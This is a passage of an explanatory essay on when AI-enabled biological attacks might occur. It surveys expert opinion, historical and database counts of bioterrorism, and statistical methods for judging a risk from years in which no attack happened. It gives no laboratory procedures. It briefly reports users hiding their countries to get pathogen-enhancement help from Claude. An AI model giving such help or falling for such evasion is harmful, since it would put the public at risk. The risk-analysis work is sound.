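# When AI-Enabled Biological Attacks Might Come, and What Their Absence So Far Shows

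## The disagreement and the terms it needs

A biological weapon combines a harmful agent, such as a bacterium, a virus or a toxin that a living organism makes, with a means of spreading it. Fakti's *The New Danger* uses a definition from the World Health Organization and the United Nations that covers deliberate harm to people, animals or plants. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans such weapons, and 189 states have joined it. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small. The anthrax letters of 2001, among the best known, killed five Americans. No biological attack has caused an epidemic in recent decades, and nobody has publicly documented an attack that AI made possible.

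In 2026 people began to argue in public about what the absence of AI-enabled biological attacks shows. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reported in August that Stanford researchers had used AI to create new viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. In September Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the kind of work that leads to vaccines can also help to engineer a dangerous pathogen. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. But MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* noted the same month that quite a few scientists thought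 existing safeguards were good enough.

### Three readings of the same quiet

François Belloux, a biologist, thinks the danger is overstated. He argues that biological weapons are hard to aim and logistically awkward, which makes them a poor choice for anyone who wants to do harm. The Argentine news site El Destape quotes him as saying that there are much better ways of killing people, with or without AI. The same article cites David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, who says that the internet and machine translation had already made sensitive laboratory protocols easier to find. He thinks AI speeds up the search, but that materials, equipment and skill remain the obstacle.

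Both men give reasons to expect few attacks, but in these remarks neither uses the record itself as evidence. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) did argue from history, writing that if such weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have managed it. They added that rarity was no reason to be sanguine about AI. Filippa Lentzos, who works on science and international security at King's College London, has since said she is most concerned at present about states and organisations that already have scientists and laboratories, whose expertise AI amplifies. (Her remark comes from a Guardian analysis, by way of the Greek news site Enikos' *MI5*.) So a person can find the record reassuring about lone amateurs and still worry about a state laboratory.

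Amodei expects a biological attack eventually if AI makes one easy to carry out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he fears that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The claim doesn't include a date.

Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary biologist at the MIT Media Lab, is more guarded about timing. In *Anthropic Park 2*, the virologist Wain-Hobson quotes him as saying of the Anthropic cases that "None of this is evidence of an imminent bioweapons attack", but also that he was "very, very worried". Esvelt pointed to AI that can accelerate advanced biology, a medicine supply chain that depends on raw materials from overseas, and falling trust in the institutions that would respond to an outbreak. Only the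 first directly makes an attack more likely, while the other two mostly make an attack worse once it has happened.

Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that much can be concluded either way from the record of past attacks. She told Transformer that people who assess cyberattacks have a huge sample of successes and failures, whereas for biological attacks "there are less than a couple dozen throughout all of history". With so few cases, she finds it hard to say whether lack of knowledge or something else has held people back. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, is similarly uncertain about the future. Asked how far off a custom-made, highly contagious and lethal pathogen might be, he said that he was not sure, and that this was "very, very worrying".

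People who aren't reassured by the absence of attacks often conflate two claims. One is about the past, that we have been lucky because the chance of a disaster was already substantial and none happened. The other is that this absence will soon end, which could be true even if the chance so far was tiny and luck played no part. In the passages above, Amodei and Esvelt argue mainly about the future.

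### Low risk and luck as rival numbers

The annual probability of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year. "The risk is low" and "we were lucky" are both claims about this probability, and the second implies a higher number than the first.

Suppose one person puts the annual probability of a biological attack starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people at 0.1%, and another puts it at 3%. (Both figures are invented, and both people assume that the chance stays constant and that one year does not affect the next.) No such epidemic has occurred in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. If the first person is right, the chance of that was 0.999 to the power of 25, or about 97.5%. If the second is right, it was 0.97 to the power of 25, or about 47%. The 25 years are consistent with both estimates, so the first person can say the risk is low and the second can say we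 were lucky.

The years without an attack are some evidence for the lower figure. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is 97.5 divided by 47, or about two. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about two to one. That is a modest shift, given that the higher figure is thirty times the lower.

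The assumption that the annual chance of an attack stays constant matters most in an argument about AI. A third person could hold that the chance was 0.1% a year until recently and is 3% now. Twenty-five years without an attack are almost as likely if that person is right as if the risk has always been low, so they barely help us choose between the two views.

With no epidemics to count, people who estimate the risk turn to other evidence, and it comes with its own vocabulary:

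- An attempt rate is the number of people, per million per year, who seriously try to carry out an attack of the defined kind.
- A near miss is an attempt or accident that did little harm but could have done much more had a few circumstances differed.
- A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of accurate predictions, whose judgement researchers sometimes set beside that of specialists.
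- An observer selection effect is a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. If a past epidemic had killed everyone, nobody would be here to remark on it, so survivors always find a history without one. How far this matters for epidemics that would have left most people alive is a separate question.

### Naming the event

Unlike the worked example, public statements often don't specify what would have to happen or how many people would have to die. The Star says that a major catastrophe "remains unlikely, most experts say", but gives no death toll or time period. One reader could fairly take that to mean a one in a hundred chance per year, and another a one in a hundred chance per century.

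The events in this debate differ a good deal in how often they have happened:

| Event | What it covers | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Any deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to cause harm, including a poisoning that kills nobody | A few dozen since 1970, by The Star's count; one was a cult's poisoning of salad bars with salmonella |
| Fatal biological attack | A biological attack that kills at least one person | Some cases, among them the anthrax letters (five deaths) |
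| Attack-caused epidemic | An epidemic that a biological attack starts, above a stated number of deaths | None in recent decades |
| Human-caused epidemic | An epidemic that an attack or an accident starts | A separate record, because laboratory accidents count too |
| AI-enabled attack | A biological attack that would have failed, or that nobody would have tried, without help from an AI system | None publicly known |

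Even the figure in the top row is unsettled. Batalis gives fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in all of history, while The Star gives a few dozen since 1970. These figures conflict if they refer to the same thing, but presumably the two sources define "attack" differently.

An attack-caused epidemic with deaths is also a fatal attack, so it can't be more likely than a fatal attack, which in turn can't be more likely than an attack of any kind. Applying evidence about one of these events to another requires an argument. The anthrax letters of 2001 are some evidence about people's willingness to kill with a pathogen, but very little about the chance of starting an epidemic, because anthrax seldom passes from person to person. A count of poisonings is even less relevant to that chance.

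Estimates within a single row can also use different death thresholds. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, use 10,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and superforecasters, asks about more than 100,000. Events above the higher threshold are necessarily rarer, so treating the two estimates as forecasts of the same event would create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

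Accidents also need to be distinguished from attacks. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, told Axios that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. Such a release could start a human-caused epidemic, but it would not be an attack, because nobody would have meant it to happen then and there. A count of attacks alone would therefore exclude it.

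"AI-enabled" is independent of all the other terms, so a small poisoning could qualify and a terrible epidemic might not. The definition depends on what would have happened without AI, so an attack is not AI-enabled if the attacker consulted a chatbot but would have succeeded anyway. This makes the category hard to apply, because an investigator who finds a chat log still has to judge what the user could have done without the chatbot. An attack can be AI-enabled with a human in charge from start to finish, so the term does not require an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using other software) to act on its own. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological-weapons project or releasing a pathogen on its own.

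The kind of AI also matters. A language model is a general system, such as a chatbot, trained mainly on text. It can gather scattered knowledge, explain it and help to find out why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological material. The most familiar is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. These tools are of little use to someone who does not know what to enter or how to interpret the results. The division between language models and design tools may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the publication Transformer that he expects people to put their biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language.

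Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a task with such a system than with only other resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. Much of the argument about uplift concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from mentors, and that is hard to write down. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops most would-be attackers, better written answers will not help them much.

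### Three meanings of "when"

"When will AI-enabled biological attacks emerge?" has at least three answers, and they may lie decades apart.

One date is when AI becomes able to help with an attack. It depends on who is being helped and with what, and it may already have passed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would give uplift to people with a basic background in science or engineering. The company called the step precautionary and had not shown that the model gave such uplift. A trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI models of mid-2025. The date may well be earlier for trained scientists than for novices. In a New York Times analysis that Enikos summarised in September 2026, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy judged that chatbots had so far had a relatively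 limited net effect on the risk, and that models built specifically for biology could change this.

Another date is when the annual probability of an attack rises. This depends on more than AI's capability, because somebody also has to want to carry out an attack, obtain what it requires and get past the safeguards. The probability could therefore stay flat for years after AI became able to help, if few people tried or if defences improved at the same pace. It could also rise mainly because of cheaper laboratory services or a new conflict, with AI playing a minor part. Nobody can observe this date directly. Lentzos and colleagues forecast something close to it in 2024, when they judged that AI as it then existed was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years.

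Of the three dates, only that of the first attack would make headlines, and it depends heavily on chance. Suppose the annual probability of an AI-enabled attack above some stated death threshold jumped to 2% at the start of 2027 and stayed there. The first attack could come that year, but the probability that one had occurred would not reach 50% until around 2061, about 34 years later. Someone who used the first attack to date the rise in risk could therefore be off by decades.

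Amodei's "sooner or later" is a weak claim about the first attack, because any annual probability that stays above some fixed level, however small, makes the event nearly certain given enough time. Jha put a more precise question to Axios, asking how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, though "succeed" still needs a definition. At an annual probability of 2%, that chance would be about 90%. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) for building layered defences before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced or somebody shows that they work.

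## Counting biological attacks, and what the record misses

A careful researcher using public sources could arrive at either Batalis's count of past attacks (under two dozen) or The Star's (a few dozen). The count depends mostly on whether the researcher includes criminals as well as terrorists, and whether they include failed attempts.

### A century of cases

The usual source for the twentieth century is Carus (1998), *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a working paper by Seth Carus of the US National Defense University. Its February 2001 revision covers cases up to the end of 2000. Carus searched published sources for any case since 1900 in which a terrorist, a criminal or a state's covert operative used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. He found 269 cases to research. Terrorists, whom he defines by their political, religious or other ideological motives,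 accounted for 54 of them, and he could substantiate only 27 of those.

Thirteen of the 27 were threats or hoaxes. In six cases the group showed interest but got no further, in three it acquired an agent, and in five it acquired an agent and used it or tried to. Righetti (2025), in the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives 14 cases of terrorist interest and eight acquisitions. The eight is Carus's own figure, and the 14 is the 27 minus the threats and hoaxes. Later writers may therefore give Carus's number of terrorist cases as 54, 27, 14, 8 or 5, each of which is correct under some definition.

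The five groups that used or tried to use a biological agent did very different things. British officials believed that people associated with the Mau Mau, an independence movement in Kenya, poisoned livestock with a plant toxin in 1952. A group called Dark Harvest dumped soil contaminated with anthrax at a British military research site to protest against contamination from a wartime weapons test. The soil was in a form very unlikely to hurt anybody. Polish resistance organisations reportedly used biological agents against German forces early in the Second World War. A Polish official claimed that 200 Germans died, but nobody has confirmed this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult better known for releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, tried to spread biological agents, with no known effect.

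The fifth group is the only one Carus could verify had made anyone ill. In September 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The cult wanted to keep residents of the town of The Dalles from voting in an upcoming election.

Carus confirmed no deaths from terrorists' use of biological agents in the twentieth century. Criminals used such agents more often, in 16 confirmed cases. In one, a Japanese doctor allegedly infected colleagues and patients because he was angry about his treatment as a trainee. Together with the five terrorist cases, this makes 21, which is close to Batalis's figure.

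### The database since 1990

For more recent decades, researchers often use the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Event Database, maintained by START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. It covers ideologically motivated people and groups acting independently of any state, and includes plots that never led to an attack. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), START's report on the database, lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024. About 22% of them, or roughly 132, involved a biological agent. Most of the rest were chemical, so using the full total as a count of biological events overstates the record more than fourfold.

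Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has involved a toxin. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so none of those attacks could have started an epidemic, however competent the attacker.

Righetti cites the same database with slightly different figures. He gives 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 succeeded. For biological agents alone, he gives 130 attempts and 26 successes. The totals probably differ because START keeps adding cases. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) described an earlier version with 517 events from 1990 to 2017.

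The labels are a bigger problem than the totals. Righetti's 263 and 26 are so close to Binder's 284 and 28 that he may be counting attacks and attempted attacks but calling them successful acquisitions. These are different things, because someone can acquire an agent and never use it, or attempt an attack with material that turns out to be harmless. Elsewhere in the report, Righetti looks for people who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, and he takes only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024 from the database. That is a tenth of the 130, presumably because he applied a much stricter filter.

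### The anthrax letters of 2001

Carus's survey ends less than a year before the anthrax attack of 2001, the biological attack that most Americans would now think of first. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters included phrases such as "Death to America", and they seemed to show that foreign terrorists had begun using biological weapons in the United States.

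The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American who researched anthrax for the US government, and that he had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, so no court has tested the case against him. Righetti writes that Ivins's suspected motive was to win political support for continuing his anthrax vaccine research.

If that was the motive, it is debatable whether the letters were terrorism. A man trying to save his research programme has more in common with Carus's criminals than with a group pursuing an ideology. This fits Binder's general conclusion that sophisticated work with biological agents has been extremely uncommon and limited to criminals with inside access. A strict count of ideological attacks could therefore leave out the best-known fatal attack of recent decades, which a looser count of "bioterrorism" would include.

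Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* takes the looser view, counting the 2001 anthrax letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The essay draws on interviews with people who have decades of laboratory experience. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, refers to six commonly identified incidents of bioterrorism, fatal or not.

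### How the choices change the count

The number of biological attacks depends most on whether only deadly attacks are counted. START counts 28 attacks and attempts since 1990, while Olvera, who requires a death, counts one, although the two also differ in which motives they accept. START's count is the better guide to how often people try, and Olvera's to how often they manage to kill.

Including attacks by states affects the death toll most. Carus examined covert state operations outside war and found compelling evidence for 11 of 20 alleged cases. But he left out Japan's biological attacks on China during the Second World War because they were part of a war between states. Those attacks probably killed tens of thousands of people. Righetti mentions Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme, which killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. So the claim that biological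 weapons have killed hardly anyone can only apply to attackers without a state behind them. Leaving out states also removes some of the history most relevant to Lentzos's worry about state laboratories.

Counts of terrorism also exclude many ordinary crimes. Binder notes that four of the five toxin attacks on the US president since 2012 were plainly criminal, so START's main database omits them. START has begun a separate criminal database, which so far holds 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. About 29 involved a biological agent, always a toxin. Someone estimating what a lone person can do with a toxin should probably combine the two databases, since poisoners face much the same practical obstacles whatever their motive.

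The start year matters because the cases are unevenly spread. Nineteen of Carus's 27 substantiated terrorist cases date from the 1990s, and only eight from the ninety years before. The average is about one case every four years over the whole century, but nearly two a year over the 1990s. Carus read this as growing interest in biological agents, and he may have been right. We would also expect this pattern if people had started looking harder, because nobody made a systematic unclassified survey of such incidents until 1995. Carus's own view of the trend changed as he worked. At an early stage he had found only 12 terrorist cases, three of them from the 1990s.

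Starting the count earlier doesn't necessarily help. *Bioterrorism*, a short history by the US government's Federal Select Agent Program, includes Persian armies of the sixth century BC among its earliest examples. A count that starts there covers far more years, but for most of them nobody kept records that would let a reader tell an attack from a rumour.

### Cases that never reach the record

These counts rest on public sources, which can miss an attack or plot for several reasons. One is that the plotters may give up. Binder knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, considered ricin, a plant toxin, in 2016 before turning to a bomb. Binder thinks it possible, though unproven, that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first considered a chemical or biological one without anyone finding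 out. Such cases matter for estimating how many people try, and he argues that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do.

The police may also stop a plot and say nothing. According to a 2022 FBI report quoted by Righetti, American state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Carus gives an older indication of how much the authorities may see. In 1998 the FBI's director told the Senate that the bureau had investigated 114 cases involving chemical, biological or other weapons of mass destruction in the previous year. Carus's own list of confirmed biological cases, including hoaxes, has 153 entries for the entire 1990s. He warns that the FBI figure is hard to interpret, and an investigation isn't a confirmed case.

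Righetti finds only about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the true rate of intent was above ten a year, more than thirty times higher.

The other counts in this section can't simply be multiplied by thirty. The specialists were talking about people who intend to use ricin, many of whom may never do anything that could become an incident, so part of the gap comes from comparing intentions with incidents. Outsiders also can't check the specialists' impression. The count of eight public cases may also be too low. Ricin featured in 69% of the biological events in START's criminal database, or about 20 events, and 62% of all the events in that database took place in the United States. If the same share applies to the ricin cases, about a dozen were American, in little more than a decade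 and without counting ideological cases. The example does show that public incidents can be a poor guide to intent, at least for a well-known poison, but it is little help in estimating how many people have tried to start an epidemic.

Countries differ in how much they disclose. The United States accounts for 35% of the 541 people in START's companion database of individual perpetrators, which Binder thinks reflects the openness of American courts more than an unusual number of American plotters. Cases can also take years to become public, and START's researchers went back as far as January 2000 to look for ones they had missed. This delay makes the counts for recent years too low. 2017 was the last year in which START recorded more than ten CBRN events. The decline since then may well be real, but some of it could disappear as late cases are added.

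An attack can also be mistaken for a natural outbreak. After the Oregon poisoning, the largest confirmed case in Carus's survey, a state official blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers and dismissed the idea of deliberate contamination. Investigators found credible evidence of an attack only about a year later, after the cult collapsed, and the first official account did not appear until 1997. If the cult had not collapsed, the poisoning might still be recorded as a natural outbreak.

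The Rajneeshees had good reason to keep quiet, and Carus found that most people who had a biological agent also kept quiet. He identified only one case in which perpetrators known to have possessed an agent said so publicly, while people who claimed to have one almost never did have one. Public sources therefore probably contain too many threats relative to actual attacks. If eight of 14 interested terrorist groups acquired an agent, the success rate is 57%, but Righetti treats that as too high because acquisitions are easier to observe than failed attempts. The Oregon attack is a partial counterexample, because it succeeded and investigators still missed it.

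Health authorities could hardly overlook an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people, so the absence of any epidemic known to have been caused by an attack is much firmer evidence than the low number of known plots. But this evidence depends on investigators having correctly identified the causes of past epidemics. Researchers still dispute the origin of the 1977 influenza pandemic, which Righetti describes as probably the result of a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident.

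### Attempts that come in waves

Even a complete list of attempts could give a misleading annual rate, because attempts tend to cluster around particular groups and conflicts. Binder links three surges in CBRN attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. These surges mostly involved chemical weapons, since he finds very little sign of serious biological work by insurgents.

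China is the clearest case. Its authorities reported 24 CBRN events between 1990 and 2024 and attributed 22 of them, all in 1998, to a single group. The other 34 years had two events between them. The average of about 0.7 events a year is therefore far too high an estimate for a typical year and far too low for a year like 1998.

Clustering also means we can learn less from the cases. One group's 22 events probably share a motive and a method, and a single police operation could have ended them all, so they are closer to one observation than to 22 for predicting what another group will do. Carus largely avoids this problem by counting groups. START counts events, which is more useful for studying tactics but gives a prolific group more weight in any average.

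Righetti applies the same caution to lone attackers. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and people with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. He suggests that heavy media coverage or one shocking attack could similarly inspire imitators to try biological weapons. But he notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made such weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

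The table below sets out the main counts with their definitions and periods, and the direction in which each one probably errs.

| Event | Period | Count | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group used a biological agent or tried to (Carus) | 1900–2000 | 5 | Too low, because attackers hide and some attacks look natural |
| Terrorist or criminal used a biological agent or tried to (Carus) | 1900–2000 | 21 | Too low, for the same reasons |
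| Ideological plot or attack involving a biological agent (Binder) | 1990–2024 | About 132 | Too low for plots, but too high as a count of serious attempts |
| Ideological attack or attempted attack with a biological agent (Binder) | 1990–2024 | 28 | Somewhat too low, especially for recent years; too high as a guide to epidemics, because many cases involve toxins |
| Fatal bioterrorist attack (Olvera) | Since the 1980s | 1 | Too low if killings by criminals or states count |
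| Public ricin incident in the United States (Righetti) | Since 2000 | About 8 | Too low, and probably far too low as a measure of intent |
| Attack-caused epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths | Recent decades | None known | Probably right, unless investigators misjudged an epidemic's cause |

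## What years without an attack can show

A count of zero attack-caused epidemics, if correct, still allows a calculation. The example is again the 25 years since the anthrax letters, 2002 to 2026. A year is quiet if no biological attack started an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people. On that count, and treating 2026 as complete, all 25 years were quiet.

### The chance of a quiet run

Let p be the annual probability of such an epidemic. The chance of a year without one is then 1 − p. If p is constant and the years are independent, as in the earlier comparison of 0.1% with 3%, the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applies the same formula to surgical complications that haven't yet happened, with n counting operations instead of years. It was written for surgeons who were reporting no deaths from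 their keyhole procedures.

The table below uses four values of p. The first two are Righetti's estimates for lone attackers, without and with a specified advance in AI, but here they are only alternative guesses about the past.

| Annual probability | Chance of 25 quiet years | Likelihood ratio in favour of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 96% | 1 |
| 1% | 78% | 1.24 |
| 5% | 28% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 7% | 13 |

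If the risk had been 10% a year throughout, the chance of seeing no attack over this period would have been 7%. That isn't impossible, but it is evidence against the 10% figure. A risk of 5% a year is harder to dismiss, since it would produce the same result more than a quarter of the time.

The record barely distinguishes an annual epidemic risk of 0.15% from one of 1%, even though the higher risk implies almost seven times as many epidemics. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put about 55% on the lower one. Each further year without an epidemic multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the lower risk by about 1.009, so a ratio of 10 would take about 270 such years in total.

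JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reached a similar view without this arithmetic. *Rare Events* (2009), its report for the Department of Defense, concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has not occurred, and that people should not rely on unvalidated models. It rejected the suggestion that the urgency of the threat justified relaxing the usual scientific tests. The usual way to test two models that predict 0.15% and 1% is to wait and compare their predictions with what happens, but that would take longer than anyone can wait.

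### The highest rate that fits

One can also use the formula to find the p that would make the quiet run improbable, say only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^25 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11.3% a year. Statisticians call this the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

The rule of three, a shortcut that Eypasch credits to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley, puts the limit at about 3 divided by n, which for 25 years is 12%. It works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. Eypasch recommends the rule for more than 30 observations, but the error is still small with 20, where the rule gives 15% and the exact limit is 14%.

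The limit is the rate above which the record would be surprising. It is easily mistaken for an estimate, but it doesn't show which of the lower rates is most likely. The limit for a catastrophic attack is as high as 11% a year because 25 years is a short time, so it isn't evidence that the risk is high.

Using the limit as a cautious stand-in for the real figure can also lead to underestimating a risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how the newborn daughter of one of them was the first to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to be ill, they needed the test's false-positive rate, but there had been no false positives. A higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness. The rule of three gave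 a high rate, which implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate implied 5.3%.

The same thing can happen with AI. An increase from 0.15% to 1% a year makes an epidemic almost seven times as likely. But someone who used 11.3% as a safe baseline and added the same 0.85 percentage points would get 12.15%, an increase that seems too small to worry about.

All of this assumes that investigators would recognise an epidemic caused by an attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, tells them to ask of any count of zero how thorough the search was, and how many patients it followed for how long. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries: no reports of burglary from 99% of a city's residents mean much more than none from 10%. If investigators had only an even chance of recognising such an epidemic,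 the upper limit would double to about 23% a year.

### Turning a zero into an estimate

An estimate of p, unlike a limit, requires a prior, which is a set of judgements about how plausible each value of p was before looking at the record. Two standard priors are meant to add almost no assumptions, and each leads to a simple rule.

The older rule comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the eighteenth century asked how likely the sun was to rise tomorrow, given that it always had. Applied to yearly data, his rule of succession adds one imaginary year with an event and one without. After s events in n years, the chance of an event next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no epidemics in 25 years, this is 1/27, or 3.7%. The rule's prior treats every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

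The other rule uses a prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which adds half an event and half a non-event. The estimate is then (s + 0.5)/(n + 1), which here is 0.5/26, or 1.9%.

Two rules that are both meant to be neutral differ by a factor of two. The difference would vanish with plenty of data, but it remains as long as there are zero events, because the imaginary event is then the only one counted. The two figures are also about 25 and 13 times Righetti's 0.15%. His figure covers only lone attackers, so an estimate that included states and large groups ought to be higher, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

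The main reason is that, before any data come in, both rules put the chance of an attack-caused epidemic at 50% a year and give even odds that the true rate is above 50%. Nobody believes this about epidemics or most rare disasters. Winkler and colleagues object that such priors are unrealistic in the cases where they matter most, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection about unprecedented events. The post suggests choosing a lower starting probability based on similar kinds of event or common sense.

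Laplace's rule also gives different results depending on the length of the period it is applied to. Applied month by month, it gives a 92% chance of an epidemic in the first year, instead of the 50% it gives when applied year by year. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, offer a correction, which in this case gives 1/26, or 3.8%. So after 25 years the choice of period hardly matters, and the correction does not fix the unrealistic prior.

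A more sensible prior can use the same arithmetic with different imaginary data. Someone who thinks such an epidemic happens about once a century could start with one imaginary epidemic in 100 imaginary years, then add the 25 real years.

| Starting assumption | Annual probability before the record | After 25 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace: one epidemic in 2 years | 50% | 3.7% |
| Jeffreys: half an epidemic in 1 year | 50% | 1.9% |
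| One epidemic in 20 years | 5% | 2.2% |
| One epidemic in 100 years | 1% | 0.8% |
| One epidemic in 667 years | 0.15% | 0.14% |

The record lowers high starting estimates a lot but barely changes low ones. A person who arrives at 0.15% today with this method must have started with the equivalent of about 640 imaginary years, to which the record adds only 25 real ones. The low figure comes almost entirely from beliefs about other things, such as how hard the laboratory work is and how few people want to start an epidemic. Those beliefs may be well founded, but they don't come from the years without an attack.

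How firmly someone holds the prior matters as well as its average. Winkler and colleagues give a medical example that happens to start from 0.15%, the known risk of a serious reaction to a contrast agent used in X-rays. For a new agent, they kept that average but gave it only as much weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate fell to 0.022%. The same weakly held prior would fall to about 0.08% after 25 years without an attack, while the firmer one in the table would hardly move.

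An expert who estimated 0.15% in 2025 already knew that there had been no such epidemic, and presumably allowed for it. Taking that estimate as a prior and then lowering it because of the same years without an epidemic counts those years twice.

### The chatbot years

Capable chatbots have been public for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People who feel reassured about AI because there has been no catastrophe often have this period in mind. The question is whether AI has already raised the annual risk, for example from 0.15% to 1%.

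If the chance of an attack is 0.15% a year, the probability of four years without one is 99.4%. At 1% a year, it is 96.1%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely before ChatGPT should now favor the lower one by only 51 to 49. Even at 10% a year, four years would pass without an attack about two times in three. The exact 95% upper limit is 53% a year. The rule of three gives 75%, which is not useful because the approximation is not meant for so few years.

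Counting all four years also overstates the evidence about current systems, because the chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026. If only the last year is relevant, the ratio drops to 1.009. The absence of an attack since 2022 therefore doesn't support or undermine the case for worrying about AI, and both sides need other evidence.

### A probability that changes

If p varies from year to year, the chance of a run of years without an attack is the product of each year's chance of no attack, (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) and so on. When the probabilities are small, this product depends almost entirely on their sum. The rule of three then puts an upper limit of about 3 on the sum for the whole period, but the record cannot show how the sum is divided between early and late years.

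Even a very large recent jump in risk would fit the record. If the risk was 0.15% a year through 2025 and then jumped to 50% in 2026, the chance of 25 years without an attack would still be 48%, compared with 28% if the risk had been a steady 5% a year.

Future years without an attack would eventually be evidence against a large jump in risk. It would take about 22 such years after the supposed jump to favour an annual risk of 0.15% over one of 10% by ten to one, and about 46 to favour it over 5% by the same margin. For a rise to 1%, it would again take about 270 years.

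Extending the record back to 1946 lowers the upper limit from 11.3% to 3.6%, if the earlier years were also free of attacks. Even then, the likelihood ratio between 0.15% and 1% only reaches about 2, and the further back the record goes, the less the years resemble the present. In the 1950s nobody could order synthetic DNA, and a year when an attack was technically out of reach for almost everyone is weak evidence about a year when it isn't. A lone amateur and a superpower's weapons programme also face different obstacles, so the same decades may be informative about one and not the other.

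The years may also not be independent. The philosopher of science John Norton points out that Laplace had to assume each sunrise was independent of the last to get his result. Attempts at biological attack come in waves. If the danger depends on whether a capable group is active, and such groups last about five years, then 25 years amount to about five observations. The upper limit on the chance of an epidemic in any five-year period would then be 45%.

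Observer selection effects are a further reason to doubt that the record is a fair sample.

### What smaller events can add

Since a count of zero attacks provides so little information, researchers often look to smaller events that have happened many times. Earthquake scientists routinely do this. They can't predict a particular earthquake, but earthquakes become rarer in a regular way as their size increases, so scientists can use a record of small ones to estimate the approximate odds of a large one. JASON tried the method on terrorism, using data on 9,101 fatal attacks between 1968 and mid-2006.

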